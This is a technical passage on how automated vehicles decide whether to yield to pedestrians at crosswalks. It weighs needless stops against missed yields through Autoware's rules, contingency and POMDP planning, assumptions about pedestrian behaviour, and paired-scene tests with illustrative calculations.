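Going from 95% to 99% costs about 10 needless stops for each extra crosser caught. Going from 99% to 99.9% costs about 75. If a missed crosser is *k* times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when the real probability of crossing exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If *k* is 99, the threshold is 0.01, far below the 0.5 that researchers use in their tests. Correcting for the inflated odds removes part of this difference.

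Any useful threshold will miss some people who intend to cross, so the car needs protection that doesn't depend on predicted intention. It must brake for anybody who enters its path or is plainly about to, and it must approach slowly enough to stop in time. An emergency stop takes about 21 m from 50 km/h and about 9 m from 30 km/h. The software should also keep updating its estimate, since an intention to cross that it missed at 50 m may be easy to recognise at 25 m.

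Emergency braking protects only people who step out. If someone with priority stays at the kerb when the car doesn't slow, they are safe, but the car has still failed to yield. Only a better prediction or a more cautious approach helps that person.

### Autoware's crosswalk rules

*crosswalk design* describes an early version of Autoware, open-source software for automated driving, that relied heavily on pedestrians' positions. The vehicle stopped for anyone inside a stop area, or on course to enter it within 3 s, and slowed to 10 km/h for anyone in a separate deceleration area.

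The newer rules, in Autoware's *Crosswalk*, use predicted paths and timing. The module considers a person if their predicted path meets an attention area around the crosswalk, which also covers people who cross a little off the markings. It then finds the point where the paths of the person and the vehicle meet and calculates how long each will take to get there. The vehicle doesn't plan a stop if

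$$t_{\text{car}} + m_1 < t_{\text{person}} \quad\text{or}\quad t_{\text{person}} + m_2 < t_{\text{car}}$$

The vehicle passes well ahead of the person in the first case and well behind in the second. In every other case it plans a stop, unless the person has a red signal. The documentation's example sets *m*₁ at 4 s and *m*₂ at 13 s.

These margins are cautious. When the car is 4 s from the meeting point, it goes ahead of a person only if they are more than 8 s from it, or more than 11 m at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s. The car also plans to stop for somebody who will reach the point 10 s before it does, though it can presumably drop the plan once they have crossed.

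Dividing distance by speed gives no arrival time for a person who is standing still. An older version of Autoware's *Crosswalk* therefore uses a minimum walking speed whenever the measured speed is lower. If that minimum were 1.4 m/s, for example, a person standing 3 m from the meeting point would count as about 2 s away. If the prediction software gives that person a path onto the crosswalk, the car will plan to stop, so it could stop for the woman looking at her phone even if she never moves.

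The module treats a standing person as not intending to walk only after they have stayed still for a time that depends on their distance from the crosswalk. In the older version's example, this time is 3 s at 1 m and falls linearly to zero at 5 m. The current version also requires the vehicle to have been stationary for a set time before it stops yielding.

This rule prevents a deadlock, but it mostly shortens needless stops rather than preventing them. In the earlier illustration of a single stop, a car travelling at 50 km/h loses about 8 s by stopping and speeding up again, even if it doesn't wait. A 3 s wait raises the loss to about 11 s. The older version does avoid the stop at crossings with traffic lights, where it assumes that a person who stands still on a green signal doesn't intend to cross.

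| Setting | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|
| Length of the attention area | The car considers more people, including those who cross off the markings |
| Margin for passing ahead (*m*₁) | The car gives way to people who are further from the road |
| Margin for passing behind (*m*₂) | The car plans stops for people who would be clear long before it arrived |
| Time before a still person counts as not walking | Needless stops last longer, but slow starters get more time |
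| Minimum time the car stays stopped | Every stop for a standing person lasts at least this long |
| Hardest braking allowed for a stop (optional limit) | The car cancels fewer late stops, but some stops are harsher |

The older version recommends adjusting *m*₂ if the car yields too readily or not readily enough. Reducing it from 13 s to 5 s would remove many planned stops. An adult walking at 1.4 m/s would still be 7 m beyond the meeting point when the car arrived, but someone moving at 0.5 m/s would be only 2.5 m beyond it.

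Detection errors can also cause stops. Autoware may mistake a tree or pole for a pedestrian, or lose track of somebody and then treat them as new, and either error can make the vehicle stop suddenly. An optional setting prevents such stops at crosswalks with traffic lights by ignoring newly detected stationary objects, but the vehicle would then also ignore a real person standing still if it had only just detected them. Another option makes the vehicle stop when parked vehicles may be hiding people, even if it has detected nobody.

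The rules can also make a vehicle yield too little. In Autoware's demonstration *Driving through a crosswalk*, a dummy pedestrian stands on the crosswalk but outside the vehicle's planned path. The vehicle stops once, waits a few seconds and drives on. All the rules compared earlier give priority to someone already on the crossing, so the vehicle may have failed to yield. A developer's proposal, *feat(crosswalk): forcibly stop for pedestrians that are on crosswalk poylgon* (TakahikoHasegawa97, 2026), would add a setting that keeps the vehicle stopped until everyone has left the crosswalk. The setting is off by default, and the proposal was still awaiting approval in April 2026.

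The module assumes that the vehicle will keep a constant speed, because other software determines its exact movement later. According to the documentation, this assumption sometimes makes the vehicle's yielding too aggressive or too conservative.

### People whom predictors may serve badly

Some people stand still because they are waiting for the car. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, pedestrians often slow down or pause near a crossing to judge approaching vehicles. In simulations from *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians yielded more often when the vehicle was closer and faster, which matched observations of real traffic.

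The prediction task itself is flawed because the benchmarks define it as predicting whether a person will start to cross rather than whether they want to. If somebody wants to cross but waits because the car keeps coming, the correct answer in the benchmark is "not crossing". A car that relied on this answer would fail to yield, so the person would keep waiting and the prediction would come true. The test in German law is whether the person recognisably wants to cross, so a predictor for German roads needs training examples that record this wish separately from what the person eventually did.

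Autoware stops the car before determining whether a pedestrian intends to cross. This helps people who want to cross, because a stationary car shows them that they can go. A predictor that avoided more needless stops would have to recognise these people before the car slowed down.

Children, wheelchair users and blind pedestrians pose other problems, and the benchmark scores don't show how well predictors work for them, because an average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose that 2% of crossers use wheelchairs and that a predictor identifies only half of them but 95% of everyone else. Its overall recall is still 94%. JAAD-beh has only 686 people, so a group that makes up 1% of them would have about seven members, too few to measure an error rate.

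A child may run into the road from a standstill, leaving little earlier movement to predict from. A short track of a child playing on the pavement may also look much like the start of a crossing. Autoware's settings distinguish pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects but don't separate children from adults, so a developer who wanted larger margins for children would have to add that distinction.

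Software trained on the poses of walking people may interpret a wheelchair user's movements poorly, because the person is seated and doesn't take steps. Autoware also has no separate category for wheelchairs. If the detector classed a wheelchair user as "unknown" and a developer had switched off stopping for unknown objects to avoid false alarms, the module would not yield to that person.

Blind pedestrians may not turn their heads towards the car, so a predictor that relies on gaze could wrongly classify them as not planning to cross. They may also stand still while they listen for whether the car has stopped, which is hard to hear if it is electric. With a 3 s waiting limit, the car could start moving again just as they step out. A longer limit would protect them, but the car often can't detect who needs it. On a street with a car every 3 s, raising the limit from 3 s to 8 s for everyone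 would roughly double the delay from a needless stop, from about 67 to 138 vehicle-seconds.

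## Planning that keeps moving while still able to stop

A car that slows down early can wait until it is much closer to a pedestrian before deciding whether to stop, and by then the pedestrian's intention may be clear. The car then only has to slow down briefly for many of the people it would otherwise have stopped for.

### Slow early, decide late

As an illustration, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 s needs about 55 m to stop comfortably from 50 km/h. From 25 km/h, it needs about 9.5 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

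If the car starts braking 55 m from the crossing at 2 m/s², as it would for a comfortable stop, it will be 12 m away and travelling at 25 km/h about 4 s later. It can then release the brake and keep monitoring the pedestrian until it is 9.5 m away. Slowing down gives the system about 4.3 s more to observe the pedestrian. If the pedestrian crosses, the slowdown adds no delay, because the car would have braked the same way to stop.

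If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car speeds up again. Slowing from speed *v* to speed *u* and back loses

$$D = \frac{(v-u)^2}{2v}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

If a car brakes at *a* = 2 m/s² and accelerates at *b* = 1.5 m/s², slowing from 50 to 25 km/h and speeding back up delays it by about 2 s. Each metre at the lower speed adds 0.07 s, so holding 25 km/h for the last 12 m brings the delay to 2.9 s. A full stop delays the car by about 8 s plus the wait.

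| Response to somebody who doesn't cross | Delay to the car | Total delay if cars arrive every 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on at 50 km/h | None | None |
| Slow to 25 km/h, then speed up | 2.9 s | 6 vehicle-seconds |
| Stop and wait 4 s | 12.1 s | 79 vehicle-seconds |

In the earlier example of 100 approaches, 70 people don't intend to cross. Stopping for all of them would delay the car by 14 minutes in total, while slowing for all of them would delay it by just over 3 minutes. On an empty street, a classifier that wrongly stopped the car for 7 of them would delay it by only about 1.4 minutes, less than slowing for everyone. But with a car arriving every 3 s, the 7 stops would cause about 9 vehicle-minutes of delay, more than the 70 slowdowns, which would cause less than 7. A car that slows for everyone can also still stop for crossers whom the classifier would have missed.

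Slowing doesn't remove all the danger. If somebody steps out 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 km/h, the car hits them at about 22 km/h with this braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h would hit them at full speed, because it travels 7 m before it begins to brake.

### One shared stretch, then a branch for each outcome

Contingency planning is a general method for keeping options open in this way. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes two approaches. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until it detects a problem, then switches to a fallback. A proactive planner prepares for several outcomes in advance. Its plan has a separate branch for each outcome, but the first stretch must be the same for all of them because the car doesn't yet know which will happen.

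The point where the plan divides is the branching time *t_b*. *RACP* (2024), a paper on risk-aware contingency planning, divides the cost of a plan into a shared part and a part for each possible intention λ, weighted by its probability:

$$J = J_{\text{shared}} + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\,J_{\lambda}$$

The woman looking at her phone had an invented 0.2 probability of walking onto the crossing. A planner that had to choose a single movement might stop for her and lose 12.1 s. A contingency plan slows the car to 25 km/h and keeps two branches open. The car speeds up if she stays off the crossing, losing 2.9 s in total, and stops if she walks onto it, losing 12.1 s in total. The expected loss is 0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 12.1, or about 4.7 s.

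Such an average gives little weight to an unlikely branch, so the planner also needs a limit on risk. In the example, it could require that a safe stop stay possible throughout the shared stretch. *RACP* adds a measure of risk to the planner's objective function for a similar reason.

The later a plan branches, the more the car can learn before choosing a branch. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the latest possible branching time. It works out how long the car can follow a single movement and still reach both the option furthest ahead, by accelerating as hard as possible, and the option furthest back, by braking as hard as possible. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a learned model to generate several short-term futures, each with several continuations. For each short-term future, it selects a plan that has a fixed first stretch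 and copes well with all the continuations.

These methods don't help if the pedestrian is still undecided when the car has to choose. *RACP* notes that contingency planning assumes the other person's intention is known by the branching time. If it isn't, the cautious choice is to stop, which will be needless if the person then doesn't cross.

A developer also has to define when an intention counts as known. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, treating an outcome as settled once its probability exceeds 0.95. Below that, the planner has to prepare for both outcomes. For a pedestrian, this threshold would let the planner discard the stopping branch while there was still almost a 5% chance that the person would cross. That chance is too high if the car should stop at any probability above 1%, as in the earlier example.

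### Planning with a belief about the pedestrian

A contingency plan considers a few separate futures. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a broader model of making repeated decisions without seeing everything that matters. Its main parts are:

- States describe the situation, including facts the car can't see, such as whether somebody is crossing behind a parked van.
- Observations are what the sensors report.
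- The belief is a probability for each state, given everything observed so far.
- Actions are the car's choices, such as how fast to go.
- The reward gives points for progress and deducts them for danger.

After each action *a* and observation *o*, the software updates its belief *b*:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here *T* is the probability of moving from state *s* to *s′*, and *O* is the probability of the observation in the new state. Suppose the belief that the woman will cross is 0.2. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 60% of people who are about to cross look up from their phones, compared with 10% of those who are not. If she looks up, the belief rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected reward, including the reward from later decisions, so it can slow down now because another second of observation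 is likely to improve its next decision.

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) applied this to a crosswalk partly hidden by a large parked vehicle. The state consisted of the car's speed, its position along a 60 m path and whether a pedestrian was crossing. The car observed how much of the area ahead was hidden and whether it had detected a pedestrian, then chose a speed between 0% and 100% of the desired speed. It earned 100 points for finishing the path, and lost 50 for failing to yield and 5 for going faster than 6 m/s when it couldn't see a pedestrian crossing.

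Thornton compared this planner with a simple rule that slowed the car in proportion to the hidden area. In a simulation with a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the car using the simple rule slowed down, then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian. With the POMDP planner, the car slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the parked vehicle, because the steering software's look-ahead distance was shorter at lower speeds and it could no longer find a way around. Thornton called this too conservative. When the pedestrian was in view, the car using the POMDP planner barely got around the parked vehicle but stopped correctly at the crosswalk.

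Two simplifications probably contributed to this caution. In Thornton's model, a pedestrian's presence made a detection only modestly more likely, so a clear view would have done little to lower the estimated chance that someone was there. Thornton singled this out for improvement. The solution method also assumed that all uncertainty about the state would disappear after the car's next action, so it gave no value to moving forward for a better view, as a human driver usually would near a parked van.

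In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues later chose the planner's objectives by a method that derives engineering requirements from human values. They tested the resulting speed control on a real vehicle on a closed course.

Setting the rewards is generally difficult. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combined a POMDP with automatic emergency braking. Depending on its settings, the car either drove so cautiously that it never needed the emergency brake, or passed obstacles faster and needed the brake every time to avoid a collision. The second setting avoids needless slowing but relies entirely on the last safeguard.

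### Two crosswalk controllers in simulation

Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks*, tested early slowing on a simulated road with a speed limit of 16 m/s (58 km/h). Their controller predicted whether a pedestrian would accept the gap in front of the car, and planned the car's movement 5 s ahead. They compared it with a rule that did nothing until the pedestrian started to cross, then always tried to stop. Each controller met 500 pedestrians, one at a time, about 80% of whom intended to cross.

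| Average result | Early slowing | Rule-based stop |
|---|---|---|
| Time to destination, all pedestrians | 9.47 s | 11.14 s |
| Time to destination, people who didn't intend to cross | 8.74 s | 8.27 s |
| Closest distance to a pedestrian | 33.7 m | 20.1 m |
| Collisions | 0 | 4 |

The early controller was both quicker and safer overall, mainly because it seldom had to stop completely. But it slowed for people who were only walking past, which added about 0.5 s each time. Calculated back from the averages, the time saved was about 2.2 s for each person who crossed. Slowing early would therefore save time overall if more than about 18% of people crossed. In the example with 30 crossers among 100 people, it would save about 65 s on the crossers and lose about 33 s on the others.

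The rule-based controller was a weak baseline because it made no predictions and reacted only once the pedestrian started walking. It therefore made no needless stops that another controller could remove. The simulated pedestrians apparently chose gaps as the early controller predicted, which real people would do less reliably. They also decided only once, when a gap opened, and kept to that decision, so the car's slowing down could not prompt anyone to step into the road.

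A comparison by Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, favours a controller that keeps its speed until the pedestrian starts to move towards the crosswalk. The controller then chooses between driving on, braking gently, braking hard and, if it is too late to stop, speeding up to get clear. They ran this controller and a version of Thornton's POMDP through 750 simulated crossings each, and both kept a safe distance in every run. The POMDP braked earlier and more gently for some crossers, but it also slowed for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass.

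The comparison was somewhat unfair to the POMDP. Its model included the pedestrian's posture, which might have helped identify waiting pedestrians, but Kapania and colleagues fixed this at "stopped". The speed limit in the simulation was also only 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). At that speed, gentle braking takes about 5 m, so the car had done its early slowing before the test began.

Kapania and colleagues then drove a real car towards a virtual pedestrian at up to 7 m/s (25 km/h). When the pedestrian stepped out 2.5 s ahead of the car, the car braked at 5 m/s² and overshot its stopping point by nearly 2.5 m, almost half of its 5 m safety margin. They also require the car to wait for a crossing to "materialize before yielding", which conflicts with the German duty to yield, as that duty can begin while the person is still on the pavement.

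### What the planner may assume about people

A car can't stay able to stop all the way to the crossing unless it slows almost to a standstill. With the same reaction time and 4 m/s² braking, it may do no more than about 17 km/h when it is 5 m away and 9 km/h when it is 2 m away. At some point it has to commit to driving on, and from then until its rear has passed, it relies on nobody stepping out. If the car is *L* metres long, that takes

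$$t = t_r + \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{L}{v}$$

For a 4.5 m car, the shortest possible time is 2.0 s, at about 22 km/h. A slower car stops in less space but takes longer to pass. The woman a step from the kerb could be in its path in about 1 s, so slowing alone cannot guarantee her safety. To drive past her, a planner has to assume there are some things she won't do.

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. The original paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), requires the car to prepare for the worst case within "reasonable assumptions". For example, a car may assume that the one ahead will not brake harder than a stated limit. According to the paper,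 driving would become "over defensive" without similar assumptions about people and vehicles hidden from view.

If an assumption is false, the car may hit somebody without being to blame under the rules. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) criticises RSS on this point. RSS mainly aims to exclude responsibility, which is different from showing that no unreasonable risk remains, and its developers do not disclose how they assess that risk.

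IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, lists the assumptions that developers must consider. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the assumptions limit speed, reaction time and how quickly the person can change direction. The overview gives symbols for these limits but no values. One stated aim is to avoid constraining the vehicle unnecessarily. IEEE's standards association also lists a 2024 guide to applying the assumptions and a 2025 amendment.

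Pedestrian speed matters a great deal. The overview lists measured speeds, including an average of 1.5 m/s at an unsignalized crosswalk, laboratory maximums of 1.8 m/s for walking and 4.0 m/s for jogging, and a highest running speed of 12.4 m/s. The illustrative table shows how close to the car's path a person must be to reach it after the car commits and before it passes.

| Highest speed the planner assumes | Car at 25 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
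|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Within 3.0 m | Within 3.8 m |
| 1.8 m/s | Within 3.6 m | Within 4.6 m |
| 4.0 m/s | Within 8.1 m | Within 10 m |
| 12.4 m/s | Within 25 m | Within 32 m |

A planner that assumed any pedestrian could move as fast as the fastest runner would have to stop for people on the far side of a public square. Assuming a normal walking speed removes nearly all those stops, but leaves the car unprepared for a jogger or a running child.

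### Presuming that pedestrians obey the rules

Set-based prediction calculates every position a person could reach under stated limits, and the planner keeps the car out of that area. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, combine physical limits with legal ones. Their default limits are a speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². The predicted area is the overlap between where the person could physically get to and where traffic rules would allow them to be:

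$$\mathcal{O} = \mathcal{O}_{\text{dyn}} \cap \mathcal{O}_{\text{rule}}$$

Limiting the pedestrian's assumed acceleration is enough to remove many stops for people standing still. In the 2.0 s that a car at 25 km/h needs to stop, a person starting from rest can move only 1.2 m, compared with the table's 3.0 m for a person who instantly reaches 1.5 m/s. Errors in measuring the person's position, about 0.2 to 1 m in the test data, again enlarge the area the person might reach.

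The software assumes that pedestrians obey the law and stay off the road except at crossings where they have priority. If somebody steps onto the road elsewhere, it assumes that they will stop at once, which takes about 1.6 m for a person walking at 1.4 m/s. If they can no longer stop in that distance, the software drops this assumption and predicts that they will walk straight across in a corridor 2 m wide. It also raises the speed and acceleration limits it assumes for a pedestrian when it measures them exceeding those limits. Each change applies only to the person who broke the rule. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a page about the group's prediction tool, points out that dropping an assumption enlarges the predicted area and leaves the car less room to drive.

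These legal presumptions prevent needless stops along ordinary pavements and where pedestrians have a red signal. They don't help at an unsignalized crossing where pedestrians have priority, because walking onto it is lawful, so only the physical limits keep the predicted area small there.

Pedestrians can also exceed the assumed physical limits. A child who bolts from a standstill at 3 m/s² covers 1.5 m in the first second, five times what the default limit allows. The software adapts once it measures the movement, but by then the car may be committed to driving on. Koschi and colleagues suggest that if a system recognises a child playing by the road, it could switch off the presumptions of lawful behaviour in advance.

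In a test on 11 walking pedestrians, the predicted areas contained every recorded position over 2 s. With so few people, that result is still compatible with up to about 24% of pedestrians leaving the predicted area at some point.

Limits taken from recorded behaviour can shrink the area a pedestrian is predicted to reach. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of two automated vehicles that cannot proceed at a zebra crossing because this area is far too large. It narrows the area by using recorded movements of people who were behaving similarly.

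A calibrated prediction region has a stated error rate. In its simplest form, the developer measures how far predictions missed the true positions of, say, 99 people, and draws a circle around each new prediction with the 95th smallest error as its radius. If the next person comes from the same population, the circle will contain them with a probability of at least 95%. That probability is an average, so the circle could fail far more often for children and still meet the target. The guarantee may also stop holding once the car starts using the regions, because the car will drive differently and people may respond differently.

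When an assumption fails, emergency systems have to limit the harm. *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that estimates the risks of braking, steering within its lane and carrying on, then chooses the least risky option. In tests on a real vehicle, steering avoided some collisions that braking alone would not have. Emergency steering makes a false assumption less harmful, but a car that stays in its lane can move aside only a little.

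### Clearances from accident statistics

A developer can start from an acceptable accident rate instead of a worst case. Böddeker, von Wendorff and colleagues call this conscious risk taking in *Automated Driving Safety*. They argue that even safe human drivers balance the risk of a hidden pedestrian against the speed of traffic, and that an automated car needs to make the same choice explicitly. They take an acceptance criterion from pedestrian accident statistics and use it to derive the minimum distance a car should keep when passing people beside the road.

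As an invented example of such a calculation, suppose a developer accepts one collision per 10 million km and the car passes 50 people per kilometre. That allows one collision in 500 million passes. If one person in 100 million steps out without looking in any given second, the car may spend at most 0.2 s per pass in a position where it would hit someone who stepped out. At 25 km/h, with pedestrians walking at 1.5 m/s, that requires a clearance of about 2.7 m. If the car can't keep that distance, it has to slow down further or stop.

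If only one person in a billion steps out each second, the same car needs almost no clearance. The clearance therefore depends heavily on how often people step out, which accident records alone can't show because they count collisions but not the people whom drivers passed safely. The approach still has an advantage over assuming a fixed worst case, because anyone who thinks the car stops too often or too rarely can see which number to dispute.

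### A crosswalk policy with adjustable caution

In *Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Chao (2019) used the university's test car to develop an adjustable policy for unsignalized crosswalks. Chao describes current systems as sometimes too slow and wanted one policy that could drive either cautiously or assertively. For example, a car might need to be more cautious near a school and more assertive in a dense city.

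The policy predicts when each pedestrian will be on the crosswalk and when the car would be, and lets the car go only if the two periods don't overlap. The car can pass before a pedestrian arrives or after one has left, without waiting for the whole area to empty. The policy considers only pedestrians within a circle around the crosswalk, and developers can change the circle's radius. In one simulation, Chao extended the radius by 2 m and had pedestrians walk along the side of the road, which is a useful test for needless stops.

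Other parts of the software favour stopping. About 150 rules vote on what the car should do, and the software picks the most urgent manoeuvre, so a single vote for an emergency stop overrides any number of votes for driving on. The software may call an emergency stop merely because it can't place a pedestrian on its map. Adding a rule to such a system can make the car stop more often, but can't by itself cancel a stop that another rule votes for.

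Chao also measured how far away pedestrians were when human drivers committed to crossing. The average was 3.4 m on one measure and 2.2 m on another. At 1.47 m/s, the mean walking speed Chao cites, a pedestrian covers those distances in 2.3 s and 1.5 s, close to the 2.0 s that a slow car needs in the illustrative calculation. Human drivers seem to leave roughly as much time as the car needs, and sometimes less, presumably because they expect the pedestrian to adjust.

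### When slowing down invites people to cross

Early slowing can draw people into the road, as gentle braking did in Wongpiromsarn's example. *Formalizing Human-Machine Communication in the Context of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gopalswamy, Saripalli and colleagues, 2020) builds this effect into a POMDP about who will cross first. In the model, a reckless pedestrian who had meant to wait decides to go first with probability 0.9 if the car slows near the crosswalk and 0.3 if it slows from far away.

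These values would favour early braking, but Gopalswamy and colleagues had to assume them before the results of their own field study were available. The human-participant data described earlier suggest the opposite, since people started to cross sooner when the car began braking earlier. But those cars then stopped, so the data don't show how people respond to a car that slows and then continues.

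Human drivers often keep moving while still able to stop. The field study recorded 1,738 encounters between ten drivers and pedestrians near crosswalks, some with traffic signals. The drivers slowed but kept going in 726 and stopped completely in 413. Gopalswamy and colleagues also cite research in which drivers slowed first in unclear situations, then sped up or stopped depending on how the pedestrian responded. Pedestrians are therefore used to cars that slow without stopping, though they may find it harder to tell what a driverless car will do.

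Inviting a pedestrian to cross is dangerous only if the car can't stop when they step out. In Wongpiromsarn's example, the gently braking car was too close and too fast to stop. A car that starts slowing 55 m away can stop for anyone who steps out before the car is 9.5 m away.

The remaining danger is that somebody steps out within those last metres. In the example, slowing raises the chance of somebody stepping out from 0.001 to 0.01. Suppose that a car driving on at 50 km/h hits anyone who does. Its expected harm, measured by the squared impact speed in m/s, is 0.19. If everyone who stepped out in front of the slower car did so too late for it to stop, its expected harm at 25 km/h would be 0.48. Slowing early is therefore safer only if fewer than about 40% of them step out within the last 9.5 m. The car can reduce that share by not speeding up until it has passed, because somebody who took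 the slowing as permission to cross may step out just as it accelerates.

Early slowing is clearly better than a full stop when a pedestrian may or may not cross, because a stop invites them to cross even more strongly and delays the car and the traffic behind it far more. Slowing is also right for someone who has priority and seems to want to cross, since the car should invite that person to go. It is harder to justify for a bystander who shows no sign of crossing.

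Early slowing also requires the system to detect the person in time. If it first detects somebody 25 m ahead while driving at 50 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² would leave the car doing about 40 km/h at the crossing. Slowing this gently would signal that the car was yielding when it was still going too fast to stop, so it should instead brake hard or, if the person is clearly not going to cross, keep a steady speed.

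## Requirements and tests that count needless stops

To find out whether better prediction or early slowing has removed needless stops without adding missed yields, a developer has to count both errors in the same test. Counting only collisions is not enough, because a car that never moves would pass, and a car that stops for everybody near a crossing would do almost as well.

### Why a safety test misses the problem

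Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. The crosswalk specification that Qi and colleagues used has one of each. The car must never be on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is, and it must eventually reach its target, so a car that stays parked satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property.

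The second condition is still too weak to prevent needless stops, because "eventually" has no deadline. A car that made fifty needless stops on the way would satisfy it. A time limit *T* on reaching the target *t* would help:

$$\Diamond_{\le T}\, t$$

A time limit on the whole trip has to allow for red lights and queues. If it allows three spare minutes, a car can make 14 needless stops of 12 s each and still arrive in time. A requirement therefore has to count needless stops directly.

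Some safety metrics improve when a car stops needlessly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. If needless stops stretch a one-hour drive to 66 minutes and the risk per kilometre stays the same, the death rate per hour falls by 9%, although nobody is safer. Measuring deaths per kilometre avoids this distortion but still doesn't penalise the stops.

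### Pairs of scenes

A test can detect overcautious stopping by pairing a scene where the car must give way with one where it must not stop. The two scenes should differ only in the evidence that determines the right response. These examples follow the German test of recognisable intention.

| The car must give way | The car must not stop |
|---|---|
| A woman at the kerb puts her phone away, faces the road and looks at the car | The same woman, at the same spot, keeps reading her phone with her back to the road |
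| A man walks up to the crossing and turns towards the road | The same man walks past the crossing along the pavement |
| A wheelchair user waits at the kerb, facing the crossing | The same person waits at the same spot, facing a friend on the pavement |
| A police officer in the road signals the car to stop | The same officer, in the same place, waves the car through |

The car should pass a pair only if it handles both scenes correctly. A car that always stops or never stops gets half the individual scenes right but passes no pairs. A car that stops at random with probability *q* passes *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs on average, which is at most a quarter. A car therefore has to tell the scenes apart to score high.

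The difference must also appear at least 4 s before the car would arrive, because the car needs that long to stop comfortably from 50 km/h. If the woman turns towards the road only 2 s before, the scene tests emergency braking. Some realistic scenes remain ambiguous until the last moment, and slowing down is then a sensible response. Testers should include such scenes but score them on delay and safety, without requiring the car to predict what the pedestrian will do.

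Developers could also train software to pass the pairs by recognising a prop. If everyone holding a phone stayed on the pavement, the software might learn that people with phones never cross. Testers can prevent this by varying clothing, lighting, position and whether people with a given prop cross, and by keeping some pairs secret. They also have to label the scenes separately for each jurisdiction, because the duty to yield differs. California's statute, for example, does not expressly require drivers to yield to the woman at the kerb in either scene.

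Many published tests, including those by Salem and colleagues and by Sisask and colleagues, cover only cases in the left-hand column. Chao's simulation of people walking along the roadside is a rare test of a case in the right-hand column.

### What to measure

Four measures together make it hard for a developer to improve one result by hiding a problem elsewhere:

- Needless stops per 100 approaches in which nobody nearby intends to cross or has priority. If the count covered all approaches, the rate would fall whenever the car moved to a street with more people crossing, even with the same software.
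- Missed yields per 100 approaches in which somebody is crossing or entitled to cross. This has to include people who stay at the kerb because the car didn't slow down.
- Delay to the car and to the traffic behind it. A car that crawled past every bystander at walking pace would make no full stops but would still hold up the street.
- Hard braking, for example at more than 4 m/s². A car can avoid some needless stops by deciding later, but it then has to brake harder when somebody does cross.

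The European Commission already uses the 4 m/s² threshold as the target maximum deceleration when an automated vehicle brings itself to a safe standstill, except after a severe failure.

Experimenters on a test track know what each pedestrian is supposed to do, but on a public road reviewers have to judge afterwards whether a pedestrian intended to cross, and the outcome can mislead them. Someone who stays on the pavement after the car stops may have wanted to cross but distrusted the car, and someone who crosses may have decided to do so only because it stopped. Reviewers should therefore watch the video only up to the moment when the car had to decide whether to stop, without knowing which software version was driving, and be able to mark a case as unclear. The results should include the share of unclear cases, because a developer could otherwise hide many errors by marking them as unclear.

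### Comparing two software versions

In this invented example, a developer has a cautious version A and a more assertive version B. Each drives 1,000 approaches at 50 km/h. In 300 of them, somebody wants to cross and has priority. The other 700 involve only bystanders.

| Invented results | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Needless stops in 700 approaches | 140 (20 per 100) | 49 (7 per 100) |
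| Missed yields in 300 approaches | 3 (1 per 100) | 6 (2 per 100) |
| Delay to the car from needless stops | 28 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Delay including traffic behind, one car every 3 s | 184 vehicle-minutes | 65 vehicle-minutes |
| Approaches with braking above 4 m/s² | 5 | 14 |

The two versions would score the same on a test that counted only collisions. The other rows show that B makes 91 fewer needless stops than A but has three more missed yields, so it avoids about 30 needless stops for each additional missed yield. A is better if the developer considers a missed yield 99 times as bad as a needless stop, as in an earlier example, but B is better if the ratio is 20. B also brakes hard more often, which is another reason to be wary of it because hard braking can lead to rear-end collisions.

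B almost certainly makes fewer needless stops, since the 95% interval for the reduction is about 9 to 17 per 100 approaches. But we can't tell from this test whether B is worse at yielding, because there were only nine missed yields in total, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three to six about half the time.

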